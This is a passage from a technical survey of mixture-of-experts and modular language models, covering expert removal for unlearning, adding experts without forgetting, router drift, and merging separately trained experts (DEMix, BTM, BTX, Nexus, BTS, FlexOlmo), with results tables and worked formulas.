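The researchers conclude that most domain-specific learning happens in the expert layers, which seems right for this model. But web text and news both exceed 100%, which raises the average and makes removal look more complete than it usually is. The other six domains fall between 65% and 87%. After removal, the model still predicts medical papers clearly better than one that never trained on them, presumably because the shared attention layers and embeddings were trained on them.

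Surprisingly, removing the web-text or news expert led to higher perplexity on that domain than never training on it. This may be because the retrained models had a replacement expert, trained on books from Project Gutenberg, so they had eight experts to mix instead of seven. Training on books may also help with general prose. The higher perplexities don't mean that the model forgot those two domains more thoroughly, since its shared layers had still trained on them.

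### Removing an expert from BTM

BTM experts share no layers, but they all start from the same seed model. Li and colleagues removed experts from five sets, each started from a different seed, again with 125 million parameters per expert. When the seed had trained on all eight domains, removing the relevant expert raised average perplexity by 9.4, from 17.2 to 26.6. When the seed had trained only on JavaScript code, perplexity rose by 13.6, from 19.2 to 32.8. The increases for seeds trained on Wikipedia, general web text or StackOverflow were between 11.8 and 12.7.

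The other seven experts explain much of the difference. With the first seed, they all started as copies of a model already trained on the missing domain, and they retain some of what it learned. With the JavaScript seed, none of them has trained on that domain, so this case is close to the retrained models in the DEMix test. But part of the higher perplexity must come from the JavaScript seed being a worse starting point for English text, since the full set of experts was also worse with that seed.

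Both studies measured the effect only on the missing expert's own domain. Ideally, removing an expert would not affect performance on other domains, but it is more likely to do so if the expert is broad. DEMix would probably get worse at contracts and computer code without its web-text expert. Gururangan, Li and colleagues suggest that developers could remove C-BTM experts to prevent unwanted output with little effect on other content, but they did not test this.

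### When removal is a guarantee

A developer who has to delete data for legal reasons needs more evidence than a rise in perplexity. Li and colleagues write that after an expert is removed, its data will "never influence future model predictions". Whether that is true depends on how the developer trained the remaining experts.

DEMix can't offer such a guarantee because of its shared layers, and BTM can offer one only if the seed model never trained on the data. That is hard to check when someone else trained the seed on a large web collection.

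New experts in BTM can start from an average of existing ones, so deleting the medical expert may leave part of its weights in a later COVID-19 expert. To keep the guarantee, a developer would have to start every expert from the original seed, or also delete every expert that descends from the removed one.

Overlap between domains matters even if the developer meets both conditions. A news article may also appear in a web collection, and Reddit users may quote long passages from it. Removing the news expert deletes the influence of the copy in the news collection but not of the others. Removal therefore guarantees that a particular set of files no longer influences the model, but the model may still have learned the same information from other files. Li and colleagues mention overlap in a footnote and leave its effects to future work.

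Some methods average the experts' attention layers after separate training, and a developer can undo an average exactly. If $\bar\theta$ is the average of $D$ experts' weights, the average without expert $d$ is

$$\bar\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{D\bar\theta - \theta_d}{D-1}$$

Suppose one weight has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 in four experts, averaging 5. Removing the last expert gives (4 × 5 − 8)/3 = 4, the average of the other three. Fanì and Ersoy use this formula and also calculate their router from sums over the domains, so they can subtract one domain's contribution. They call this perfect unlearning. But the other domains' contributions to the router were calculated from text that had passed through the old averaged layers, so exact removal would require recalculating those contributions too. It would also require a seed that had never trained on the removed domain's data.

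Data owners may care whether a model can reproduce particular documents, and perplexity is a poor test of that. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematics documents and checked whether any of ten continuations nearly matched the original. The standalone mathematics expert reproduced 1.6% of the documents, and FlexOlmo with that expert included reproduced 0.7%. A public model trained on none of the mathematics data still reproduced 0.1%, because some text is predictable from its opening. Even completely removing the mathematics data might not bring the figure to zero.

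### Designing models for removal

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 train models so that developers can later remove a domain, usually because the knowledge is dangerous. These models share layers across domains, so removal isn't guaranteed to be complete. The projects aim to get close to a model trained on data with that domain filtered out.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small feedforward module for each sensitive domain to an ordinary transformer. Text from a domain always updates that domain's module, but it updates the shared weights only 30% of the time in their first experiment and 50% in a larger one. They measure how well a model predicts a text by how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted that text equally well.

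In a test on children's stories, the model scored 0.95 on topics whose module was switched on, against 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. On one topic whose module was off, it scored 0.61, and the model trained on filtered data scored 0.65. Both scores are well above zero because children's stories have much in common, so even a model that never trained on a topic can predict it fairly well.

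The researchers repeated the comparison on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, and tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Removal gave results close to data filtering in every case, and its effect on the removed domains grew with model size. The results at larger sizes are encouraging because the DEMix and BTM removal tests used only their smallest models. The researchers also tried to restore the missing abilities by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from each domain. The abilities were about as hard to restore as in filtered models, and much harder than in models in which later training had suppressed the knowledge.

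All these methods require labels showing which text belongs to the domain. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, studied what happens when some labels are missing. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories, reserved a small part of the network for Spanish and deleted that part afterwards. As they left more of the Spanish unlabelled, removal got worse, but more slowly than with filtering, because the unlabelled Spanish mostly updated the part reserved for it. BTM has no such protection. A document with the wrong label trains the wrong expert, and the effect of that training remains after the right expert is removed.

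Removing a domain that a model has already learned is harder. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) add new experts to existing mixture-of-experts models and train them on hazardous text, while the original experts train on general text and lose their hazardous knowledge. In a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, removing the new experts cut accuracy on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points and changed MMLU accuracy by less than 3 points. Some of the knowledge remained in the original experts and the shared layers, so the method needs a separate clean-up step.

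After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, accuracy on the biology test rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%, while accuracy with the best competing method rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. However, the procedure fine-tunes the model with the removable experts attached and removes them afterwards. This order suits a developer preparing a release, but it is a weaker test of what happens when someone fine-tunes the released model.

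### Different experts, same combined score

Experts can differ clearly even if a combined model doesn't make good use of the differences. The DEMix and BTM removal tests show that the mixture relied on the removed expert, but both papers estimated the mixing weights from a sample of the same domain. A router that chooses experts for each token in each layer may behave quite differently.

Fanì and Ersoy put their four experts' feedforward layers into one model and compared two ways of choosing among them. When they sent every text to the expert for its labelled domain, the model scored 86.1 on law and 97.3 on biology. With random, untrained routers, it scored 47.9 on law and 94.8 on biology. The choice of expert therefore matters a lot for law but little for biology. A merged model could score well on biology while mostly using the wrong experts, so a good score doesn't show that its router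 works as intended.

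## Adding experts after pretraining

Adding an expert to a finished model can make the model worse at an old domain, even if the old experts stay frozen and so can't forget anything, because the router may send old-domain text to the new expert. Fanì and Ersoy's test with random routers showed that bad routing can spoil a model whose experts are all intact. In a model with shared layers, a wrong choice in one block also changes the vectors that reach every later block, so even the right experts then get unfamiliar input.

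*SAME* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, calls these two sources of forgetting "expert drift" and "router drift". *MoB* (2025) calls the second "gater forgetting" and presents it as a fundamental but little-studied limit of learned routers. Shen and colleagues had already described it in 2023 and proposed a partial remedy.

Freezing the routers alone does not prevent forgetting. Chu, Pai and Ma (2026), in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, froze the routers of a mixture of experts, added no new experts and let all the other weights change. They trained four copies, each on half a billion tokens from one domain (books, mathematics, code or German). The mixture still got worse at predicting its original training text, though a dense model with a similar starting loss forgot 21% more on average. When a quarter of the new training text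 came from the original corpus, forgetting fell by about 70% in every model they tested, and the models lost only about 6% of their improvement on the new domains.

### DEMix: copying the nearest expert

To add a domain to DEMix, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues first run a sample of the new text through the model and compute its domain posterior. They then copy the most probable expert in every block and train only the copies. For example, the expert for COVID-19 papers starts as a copy of the medical expert, and the one for Project Gutenberg books as a copy of the web-text expert.

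Training lasts at most an hour on eight GPUs, with a learning rate one tenth of the original run's. The researchers check perplexity on held-out text every ten minutes to decide when to stop. Early stopping matters because some of the new domains are tiny. The contracts, for example, contain only about 1.5 million words, so an expert could easily overfit them within the hour.

For comparison, the researchers trained dense models further on each new domain. These models got steadily worse on the original eight domains, while DEMix did not. The new DEMix experts also did better than the dense models on some of the new domains, including COVID-19 papers and papers on language processing, which closely match the domains of existing experts. The dense model did slightly better on Gutenberg books. It had the advantage that training could adjust all its weights, whereas a new expert makes up only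 about 10% of a DEMix model.

The researchers then added all eight new experts to the original model at once. The table shows average perplexity before and after this change, with a column for each size of the equivalent dense model.

| Test text | Number of experts | 125 million | 350 million | 760 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight original domains | 8 | 17.8 | 14.7 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
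| Eight original domains | 16 | 17.7 | 14.6 | 13.7 | 13.4 |
| Eight new domains | 8 | 21.4 | 18.3 | 17.4 | 17.0 |
| Eight new domains | 16 | 16.0 | 14.0 | 13.5 | 12.5 |

Adding experts reduced perplexity on the new domains by 22% to 26% at every model size. This benefit did not shrink as models grew, unlike DEMix's advantage over a dense model. Training the eight new experts took at most 64 GPU-hours, about 1% of the roughly 6,100 needed to train the largest DEMix model. However, the added experts require more memory. Judging by the sizes of the original models, doubling the number of experts increases the largest one from 7 billion parameters to about 13.5 billion.

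The small improvements on the original domains came partly from medical papers, news and Reddit comments, where perplexity fell by about 2% on average. The new domains include COVID-19 papers, recent news articles and tweets, so their experts probably help with related text in the original ones.

The table compares DEMix only with itself. The researchers trained dense models on one new domain at a time, not on all eight together. So it is unclear how much better or worse a dense model would have done with the same 64 GPU-hours, especially if its training data had included some of the original text.

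### Why a weighted ensemble is hard to damage

Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues write that "forgetting is impossible" because the original model does not change. The original eight experts do stay the same, but the 16-expert model also has new weights for combining its experts, and how those weights work explains why adding experts did no harm.

Suppose a developer goes from eight experts to 16 and gives them all equal priors. If $p_j(x)$ is the probability that expert $j$ gives to a whole text $x$, the probabilities under the larger and smaller ensembles satisfy

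$$p_{16}(x) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j(x) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{8} p_j(x) = \frac{1}{2}\,p_8(x)$$

Even if all the new experts are useless for this text, its total loss rises by at most $\log 2$, or about 0.69, which over 1,024 tokens raises perplexity by less than 0.1%. Bayes' rule moves weight away from an expert as soon as it predicts badly, so a bad new expert can do harm only near the start of a text. The $\log 2$ limit holds for BTM, which averages next-token probabilities, but it holds for DEMix only if the model mixes final probabilities rather than the outputs of the feedforward networks inside each block.

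The tests also used the cached prior, so the weights were roughly right before the model read the first token. Both features make these experiments an easy test of routing. When a router picks a few experts for every token in every block, the harm from poor choices has no comparable limit.

### BTM: 64 domains in four batches

Li and colleagues used BTM to build a set of 64 experts, starting with one batch and adding more in three later rounds. The experts' domains include 13 kinds of code or code-related text and 22 categories of academic papers.

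Each new expert started from a weighted average of the experts in earlier batches. Experts in the same batch trained in parallel and learned nothing from each other.

The finished set, which has 22.4 billion parameters in total, had similar perplexity to a dense model of 1.3 billion parameters trained on all 64 domains, both on those domains and on 16 others. Training took 2,565 GPU-hours with BTM, about 42% of the 6,144 used for the dense model.

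That comparison doesn't include the computation needed to run the models. Running all 64 experts takes about 17 times as much computation per token as running the dense model. Running only the top eight, which predict almost as well as all 64, takes about twice as much as the dense model.

Performance never declined on any training domain as the set of experts grew, but the dense model's average performance on each domain declined as it trained on more domains. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, because the dense model had all 64 domains available from the start. Training a dense model on one batch after another would have tested more directly whether BTM makes updates safer, but Li and colleagues did not do this.

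They also left the effects of batch order and composition to future work. They put the eight DEMix domains first, assigned the other domains to batches at random, and made each batch larger than the last. Order could matter a lot. If Java code arrives before C#, which has similar syntax, the C# expert can start partly from the Java expert. If both arrive in the same batch, neither expert can start from the other. Experts in the last batch also trained for half as long as those in the second and third, so they depended more on the parameters they started with.

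### New languages from related ones

Languages are a natural test of this approach because a developer often knows which existing expert is closest to a new language. *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues, 2024) applied BTM to languages and called the resulting experts X-ELMs. Several of the researchers had also worked on BTM.

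The researchers started from XGLM, an openly available multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters, and trained eight copies on two languages each, grouping the 16 languages by their linguistic features. They then added four languages that XGLM had not been trained on. Each new expert began as a copy of the expert for a related "donor" language and trained on both languages. For comparison, they also continued training a single dense model on all four new languages and their donors. The table shows perplexity on the new languages.

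| New language | Donor | Original XGLM | Dense model after further training | New expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani | Turkish | 1,467 | 65.7 | 32.7 |
| Hebrew | Arabic | 1,817 | 53.1 | 26.2 |
| Polish | Russian | 212 | 17.7 | 16.6 |
| Swedish | English | 105 | 27.4 | 26.2 |

The new experts did better than the dense model on all four languages. Their perplexity was half the dense model's for Azerbaijani and Hebrew, the languages on which the original model did worst, but only 4% to 6% lower for Polish and Swedish.

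The new experts also did well on the donor languages. The Azerbaijani expert reached a perplexity of 12.7 on Turkish, compared with 13.8 for the earlier Turkish expert it was probably copied from. This is partly because it had trained on more Turkish, but Blevins and colleagues suggest that a closely related partner language also helps. The earlier experts remain available, so a developer can use whichever expert is best for each language.

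Meanwhile, the dense model got worse at the 12 languages left out of the further training. Blevins and colleagues report that its perplexity changed by 1.91 on average, about 15% of its earlier level. They describe perplexity as "decreasing" in a footnote, but they cite the figure as evidence of forgetting, so they must mean that it rose.

X-ELM avoids forgetting because its old experts do not change and because the researchers choose the expert using the known language of the test text, which leaves the router untested. This gap is fairly minor for languages, since simple programs can identify most languages from a sentence or two. It matters more for domains such as contracts and court opinions, where the right expert for a text is less obvious.

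### ModuleFormer: adding experts to a learned router

ModuleFormer has a learned router and no domain labels, so it tests the harder case. Shen and colleagues add new, randomly initialised experts to each layer and freeze the old ones. The router also needs a way to score the newcomers. For a token's vector $x$, the scores after the addition are

$$h'(x) = \begin{bmatrix} A \\ A' \end{bmatrix} \mathrm{ReLU}(Bx)$$

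The matrix $B$ and the ReLU turn the token's vector into a smaller one used for routing. Each old expert has a row in $A$ and each new expert has a row in $A'$. An expert's score is the dot product of its row with the smaller vector. Shen and colleagues freeze $A$ and $B$ and train only $A'$ and the new experts, so the old experts' scores for a given input don't change.

Yet the old experts can still lose their place. Suppose a token gets scores of 2.0 and 1.0 from two old experts. The router takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Now a developer adds an expert, and its row gives the same token a score of 2.5. The three weights are

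$$\frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0}+e^{1.0}+e^{2.5}} = 0.33, \qquad \frac{e^{1.0}}{e^{2.0}+e^{1.0}+e^{2.5}} = 0.12, \qquad \frac{e^{2.5}}{e^{2.0}+e^{1.0}+e^{2.5}} = 0.55$$

With top-2 routing, the new expert replaces the lower-scoring of the two old experts for that token. If the token is English and the new expert has trained only on Vietnamese, the result will probably be worse, even though no old weight has changed.

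Nothing in the new training data discourages this. When all the text is Vietnamese, the training loss rewards a high score for the new expert on Vietnamese tokens and is indifferent to its score on English ones. To limit the new expert's scores, Shen and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, proportional to

$$\lVert A' \rVert^2$$

which is the sum of the squared entries in the new rows. Shorter rows give smaller scores. If the penalty shrinks the new row in the example to about a third of its length, the score falls from 2.5 to 0.8. The weights become 0.60, 0.22 and 0.18, and the two old experts are again the top two.

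Their weights are still below the original 0.73 and 0.27, because the new expert gets part of the total weight even when it does not run. Rescaling the top two weights to add up to 1 would restore the original values, but the paper's router formula does not include that step. The effect is smaller in a real ModuleFormer layer, where a new expert is added to 32 old ones.

The penalty shrinks the new expert's scores on Vietnamese as well as English, so it also makes the expert less useful for Vietnamese, the language it is meant to handle. It can also only push scores towards zero, so a new expert with a score of zero for some token still outranks an old expert with a score of −1.

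### What the penalty costs

The researchers tested this on a ModuleFormer with 4 billion parameters that uses four experts of each kind per token. They trained it on 6 billion tokens of new text. Each test item gives three versions of a factual sentence, such as one about someone's birthplace, each with a different answer. The model passes if it assigns the lowest perplexity to the correct version, so guessing would score about 33%. Before the researchers added experts, the model scored 80.9% in English and 58.4% in Vietnamese.

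| Training text | Trainable part of the router | Penalty strength | English | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese only | Whole router | None | 73.8 | 66.0 |
| Vietnamese only | New rows | None | 74.5 | 68.0 |
| Vietnamese only | New rows | 0.25 | 76.0 | 64.8 |
| Vietnamese only | New rows | 0.5 | 76.3 | 64.5 |
| Vietnamese only | New rows | 1 | 78.7 | 63.0 |
| Vietnamese and English | New rows | None | 79.5 | 65.1 |
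| Vietnamese and English | New rows | 1 | 80.5 | 64.1 |

With Vietnamese text only and no penalty, the English score fell by 6.4 points despite the frozen experts and router rows. The strongest penalty reduced that loss to 2.2 points but also cut the Vietnamese gain from 9.6 points to 4.6, so a developer adjusting the penalty has to trade one language against the other.

Including English text worked much better. With about one part English to four parts Vietnamese and the strongest penalty, English scores fell by only 0.4 points and Vietnamese scores rose by 5.7, both better results than with the same penalty and no English. The English text trains the router directly on cases where the new expert is unhelpful.

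The case for new experts is weaker if a developer has the old data. Shen and colleagues also retrained all 4 billion parameters on the mixed text, and that model scored 80.1 in English and 67.9 in Vietnamese. No version with added experts matched that Vietnamese score when trained on both languages. Adding experts does require training far fewer parameters, about 150 million.

The paper also compares the method with LoRA. When Shen and colleagues trained LoRA on Vietnamese alone, the English score fell from 78.6 to 70.3 and the Vietnamese score rose by less than a point. But they applied LoRA to GPT-Neo, a dense model with 2.7 billion parameters, rather than to ModuleFormer, and the two models have different designs and starting scores. The difference between the results for LoRA and for added experts could come from the method, the base model, or both. ModuleFormer forgot less than GPT-Neo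 when the researchers retrained all the weights of both on mixed text, so the base model probably explains some of the difference.

### Retraining only the router

In *MoE-LPR*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest evidence that routing alone can cause forgetting. They turned Qwen1.5, a dense model with 1.8 billion parameters, into a mixture of experts. In each block, they kept the original feedforward network as one frozen expert and added five trainable copies of it. They also froze the rest of the original model, including the attention layers.

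The researchers then trained the new experts and the router on 24 billion tokens of Greek, Hungarian and Turkish. In the next stage, which they call the review stage, they froze the new experts too and trained only the router on a small mixture of old and new languages. The old-language part contained 138 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish, less than 1% of the amount in the first stage.

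During the review, the researchers add a term to the loss for each token in an old language:

$$-\log G_0(t)$$

where $G_0(t)$ is the weight that the router gives the original expert for token $t$. If that weight is 0.5, the term is 0.69, and if the weight is 0.9, it is 0.11. Training therefore pushes old-language text towards the original expert. The table gives average scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, reading and translation.

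| Model | New languages | Old languages |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen1.5 | 34.4 | 54.0 |
| All weights retrained, with the same small amount of old text | 41.1 | 49.7 |
| New experts, without the review | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| New experts, review without the extra loss term | 45.1 | 51.3 |
| New experts, full review | 45.1 | 52.1 |

Without the review, the score on old languages fell by 6.8 points, even though every original weight was unchanged. The dense model that Zhou and colleagues retrained completely lost less, though its retraining included some old text. The review recovered 5 of the 6.8 points without changing any expert, so most of the damage was in the routing and the knowledge was still there.

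The review didn't recover everything. One likely reason is that the router activates two experts per token, but each block has only one original expert, so at least one new expert always contributes. If the original expert has a weight of 0.9 and the best new one has 0.05, rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.95 and 0.05. The output is close to the original model's, but not identical.

The method needs some text in the old languages, but a developer who builds on someone else's model can use public documents. Zhou and colleagues took English, Chinese and Spanish documents from public collections rather than from Qwen's own training data, and about 50,000 per language were enough to get most of the benefit.

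The review also helped with languages it didn't include. On French and Portuguese, the final model scored 45.3, compared with 46.4 for the original and 44.2 for the version without the extra loss term. Both languages are close to Spanish, which the review included, so this is weak evidence that the router would work as well for a more distant language.

### Other ways to keep old text with old experts

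A more direct approach is to identify tokens from old languages before they reach the router. *Less, but Better* (2025) describes a small classifier that labels each token's language as old or new. Tokens labelled old go straight to the original expert, and the rest go through the normal router. New experts therefore contribute nothing to correctly labelled old-language tokens in that layer, which avoids the problem with top-2 routing. The classifiers go only in the layers where old and new languages have the most similar internal representations, because the router is most likely to confuse them there.

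*Grouter* (2026) changes how the new router rows are initialized. It finds tokens for which no existing expert has a high score, groups them into clusters and uses the cluster centres as the new rows. It then removes any component of the new rows that lies in the span of the old ones, so a token whose vector is a linear combination of old rows gets a score of zero for every new expert.

*Grouter* also scales the new rows to the average length of the old ones, so that all the scores are comparable. ModuleFormer's penalty does the opposite and keeps new rows short. *Grouter*'s method is meant to train mixtures of experts faster, not to prevent forgetting, so it would need a separate test on old domains after the new experts have trained.

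The new experts' starting weights also matter. DEMix, BTM and X-ELM start new experts from trained ones, while ModuleFormer starts them from random weights. When Zhou and colleagues used random weights instead of copies, their model's score fell from 45.1 to 38.4 on new languages and from 52.1 to 49.3 on old ones. ModuleFormer might therefore have learned Vietnamese better if its new experts had started as copies, although its experts are smaller and more specialised than the single feedforward network that Zhou and colleagues copied.

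### Many additions, and what isolation prevents

ModuleFormer and MoE-LPR each added experts in one round. A model in use for several years might need dozens of rounds, each adding experts that the router could choose over the old ones. *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives some reason for concern. On a classification benchmark with 100 successive tasks, a system with a single router that grew with each task performed much worse than one with a separate router for each task. The single-router version also lacked the components that identify the task, so the size of the router may not be the only cause. The benchmark also differs greatly from language modelling, where neighbouring domains overlap and a text may need several experts.

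Freezing old experts also prevents them from learning from new data. DEMix's COVID-19 expert starts from the medical expert, but the medical expert learns nothing from the COVID-19 papers. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CP-MoE*, describe this as a trade-off in mixtures of LoRA experts, where strict isolation limits transfer between tasks but shared updates can overwrite existing knowledge. Their method trains a temporary expert on the new task, then uses it to guide changes to the permanent ones. They report less forgetting than earlier methods and better results on unseen tasks, but because the permanent experts change, a developer can no longer restore the old behaviour just by correcting the router.

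## Merging separately trained experts into one model with a router

BTM keeps every expert as a complete model and combines only their final predictions. This makes experts easy to add, but each one processes the whole text without access to the others' intermediate results. A developer can fine-tune each expert separately, but the ensemble is awkward to improve as a whole because instruction tuning and similar methods are designed for a single network.

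Starting in 2024, several research groups combined separately trained experts into one network, usually a mixture of experts. A router can then choose different experts for each token in each block, and the developer can train the combined model like any other language model. But the experts' layers have to work with each other's outputs, which they never received as input during their separate training, and the router has to learn when to use each expert.

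### Branch-Train-MiX

In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) train domain experts from a seed model, as in BTM. They put the experts' feedforward layers side by side in each block and average all the other weights, including attention. This relies on the assumption that attention is less specialised than the feedforward layers. They then add a new router to each block and train the whole model on data from all the domains.

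The model known as BTX was built from Llama-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers trained a mathematics expert on 201 billion tokens, a code expert on 210 billion and a Wikipedia expert on 42 billion, and kept the original model as a fourth, general expert. They then trained the merged model on another 80 billion tokens, including some of Llama-2's original training data. BTX has about 20 billion parameters and uses 11 billion per token, with two of the four experts active.

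The table compares BTX with other ways of using the same data. Sparse upcycling makes four identical copies of Llama-2's feedforward layers and trains them together from the start.

| Model | Average of 12 tests | Mathematics | Code | World knowledge | Reasoning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 40.7 | 8.6 | 16.8 | 37.4 | 63.3 | 46.1 |
| Dense model, further training | 44.5 | 18.3 | 25.8 | 39.6 | 63.3 | 49.8 |
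| BTM, top-2 | 43.4 | 21.5 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 61.2 | 44.3 |
| Sparse upcycling | 46.3 | 28.1 | 34.7 | 34.0 | 62.3 | 51.1 |
| BTX, top-2 | 47.9 | 27.4 | 34.0 | 41.0 | 63.5 | 52.5 |

BTX had the best average score, but BTM scored higher on code, which contradicts the paper's statement that BTX wins on all tasks. BTX also retained most of its experts' abilities. Its mathematics score was 94% of the mathematics expert's, its code score was 95% of the code expert's, and it beat the Wikipedia expert on world knowledge.

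Much of the benefit comes from training efficiency. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues gave sparse upcycling slightly more compute than BTX, sparse upcycling averaged 47.3, 0.6 points behind BTX. Separate training is faster, so BTX processed 533 billion tokens in 926 GPU-days, while sparse upcycling processed 252 billion in 1,007.

### What load balancing did to the experts

The joint stage adds a penalty for uneven use of the experts. Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested the penalty's effect in shorter versions of this stage, with 10 billion tokens each.

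| Version | GSM8K (school mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BTX | 29.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 |
| No balancing penalty | 34.6 | 19.5 | 34.6 |
| No balancing penalty, feedforward experts frozen | 34.8 | 18.3 | 34.7 |
| Each expert blended from all domains | 13.9 | 17.1 | 22.2 |

Without the penalty, the routers relied heavily on the mathematics expert and hardly used the code expert. A rarely used expert can't easily recover, because an expert outside the top two gets no training signal. The model could still write some code because the mathematics expert had learned to. On its own, that expert scored 25.0 on HumanEval, about twice the seed model's score.

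The penalty brought the code expert back into use, but the routing still followed the domains only loosely. The code expert became the most used expert for both mathematics and code. GSM8K's word problems went mostly to the code expert and the original Llama-2, while the harder problems in the MATH test relied more on the mathematics expert. World knowledge questions went mostly to the Wikipedia expert. Removing the code expert from BTX would therefore probably hurt its mathematics as well as its coding.

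Freezing the feedforward experts during joint training made almost no difference, which suggests that they had already learned enough and that the joint stage mainly trains the routers and repairs the averaged attention layers. The blended version, in which each expert contained a slice of every domain's network, did much worse. This is only weak evidence that specialisation itself helps, because choosing two blended experts also means running only half of each domain's network.

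Adding an expert to a BTX model takes a lot of compute because it changes the averaged attention weights, adds a row to the router, and requires more joint training on every domain's data. The original joint stage took 23% of the total compute, or about 210 GPU-days. A shorter stage gives a worse model. In versions without the balancing penalty, the average score on the five tests was 34.6 after 10 billion tokens and 37.3 after 80 billion.

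The data requirement can be a bigger obstacle than the compute. When Shi and colleagues built a BTX model but used only public text for the joint training, it scored 16.8 on mathematics and 6.4 on code, while its experts alone had scored 50.4 and 22.4. Sukhbaatar and colleagues left instruction tuning for future work, and Morrison and colleagues later addressed merging at that stage with BAR.

### Nexus: predicting the new router row

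Gritsch, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Nexus*, tried to make additions cheaper by giving the router information about each domain. They use a separate embedding model to turn a domain's documents into vectors, and average these into a single vector $d_i$. In each block, a small network $P$ converts that vector into the expert's router row, and the expert's score for a token $x$ is

$$s_i(x) = x \cdot P(d_i)$$

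Nexus learns to turn a description of a domain into a row of router weights, whereas an ordinary router learns each row from scratch. Nexus can therefore produce a row for a new domain immediately. For every token, it also keeps the seed model's feedforward layer active, and the router adds one specialised expert.

The researchers merged four experts, trained on academic papers, books, web text and Wikipedia, each from a seed model with 2.8 billion parameters. They then added a code expert, counting its attention weights as one fifth of the average, and continued training for up to 1 billion tokens, half of them code and half earlier data. The initial joint training stage had used about 40 billion tokens.

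After this training, Nexus scored 18.8% higher on code than a model with an ordinary router that had to be retrained from scratch. This is a gain of only about 1.3 points, since the researchers report that Nexus matched the seed model's code score of 8.4. The merged model had dropped to 2.7 before the code expert was added, because its earlier joint training deliberately excluded code. Adding the expert therefore restored an ability that merging had damaged, but Nexus still reached only about 60% of the 14.3 that the expert scored alone.

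The addition lowered general performance by a modest 1.9% in relative terms, even though half of the new training data came from earlier domains.

On average, the router sent 69.1% of code tokens to the code expert, similar to the shares for the original books and Wikipedia experts, so the poor retention probably has another cause. One possibility, which Gritsch and colleagues did not test, is that the code expert's feedforward layers had trained with its own attention layers, but in the merged model they received input from averaged attention layers dominated by other models.

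Routing shares also depend on the training mixture. In a smaller Nexus model, the web-text expert received 27.6% of web tokens when the joint data followed the natural sizes of the domains, and 71.1% when every domain had an equal share. The balancing penalty explains part of this difference, because when web text makes up much of the data, sending it all to one expert would overload that expert.

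### Branch-Train-Stitch: connecting whole models

Averaging attention is unnecessary if the experts stay whole. Zhang, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *BTS*, freeze the seed model and all the experts, run them side by side, and train only a few "stitch layers" that pass information between them. BTS is short for Branch-Train-Stitch. The seed acts as a hub, and at some depths it takes in the experts' internal vectors:

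$$\tilde h_0 = g_0 h_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i W_i h_i$$

Here $h_0$ is the hub's vector for a token, $h_i$ is expert $i$'s vector, and $W_i$ is a learned matrix that converts the expert's vector into a form the hub can use. The model computes the weights $g$, which add up to 1, from the hub's vector. At other depths, information flows from the hub into each expert. The final prediction comes from the hub.

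Zhang and colleagues used a 2.7-billion-parameter seed model and experts for code, mathematics and languages other than English. They trained four stitch layers on 15 billion tokens and compared the resulting model with other methods on eight tests.

| Method | Parameters trained when merging | Parameters used per token | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | none | 2.7 billion | 24.0 |
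| BTM | none | 10.8 billion | 26.9 |
| BTX, one expert active | 7.2 billion | 2.9 billion | 25.7 |
| BTX, all experts active | 7.2 billion | 7.2 billion | 27.4 |
| BTS | 264 million | 11 billion | 28.1 |

BTS had the best average score while training the fewest parameters of the methods that learn connections, but it takes the most compute to run. Relative to BTX, BTM did much better in Zhang and colleagues' experiments than in Sukhbaatar and colleagues'. BTM performs much worse when its experts are chosen poorly, and one likely reason for the difference is that Zhang and colleagues weighted the experts using Bayes' rule, while Sukhbaatar and colleagues chose them by word frequencies.

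The learned connections also let two experts combine their skills on a task that neither does well alone. On mathematics problems in Russian, the mathematics expert scored 10.8, the Russian expert 9.6, and a BTM ensemble of the two also 9.6. BTS scored 16.0 and BTX 17.6, compared with 14.0 for the seed model after further training on the same data. All the trained methods used 2 billion tokens of Russian mathematics, and none did well without that text, so the connections apparently need some training on the combined task.

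When Zhang and colleagues combined several tasks in one prompt, the weights in the last stitch layer shifted from the multilingual expert during translation to the mathematics expert during arithmetic. This is an advantage over systems that choose one expert at the start of a text.

Since BTS leaves its experts unchanged, adding a new one should require retraining only the stitch layers. Zhang and colleagues present this as a benefit of the design, but their main experiments use a fixed set of experts, so how adding one affects performance on the old domains is unknown. Retraining the stitch layers would also require text from both the old domains and the new one.

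### FlexOlmo: no shared data at any stage

BTX, Nexus and BTS all need a sample of every domain's data in one place for the final stage. Shi and colleagues designed FlexOlmo to remove this stage, in four steps:

1. Public model: a developer trains an ordinary dense model on public text and gives it to every data owner.
2. Anchor: each owner builds a mixture of two experts, both copied from the public model's feedforward layers. One copy is the anchor expert, which stays frozen, as do the attention layers.
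3. Private training: the owner trains the other copy and its router row on the private data, with the usual next-token loss.
4. Merging: the owners send back their experts and router rows, and the developer places the experts side by side and stacks the rows into one router.

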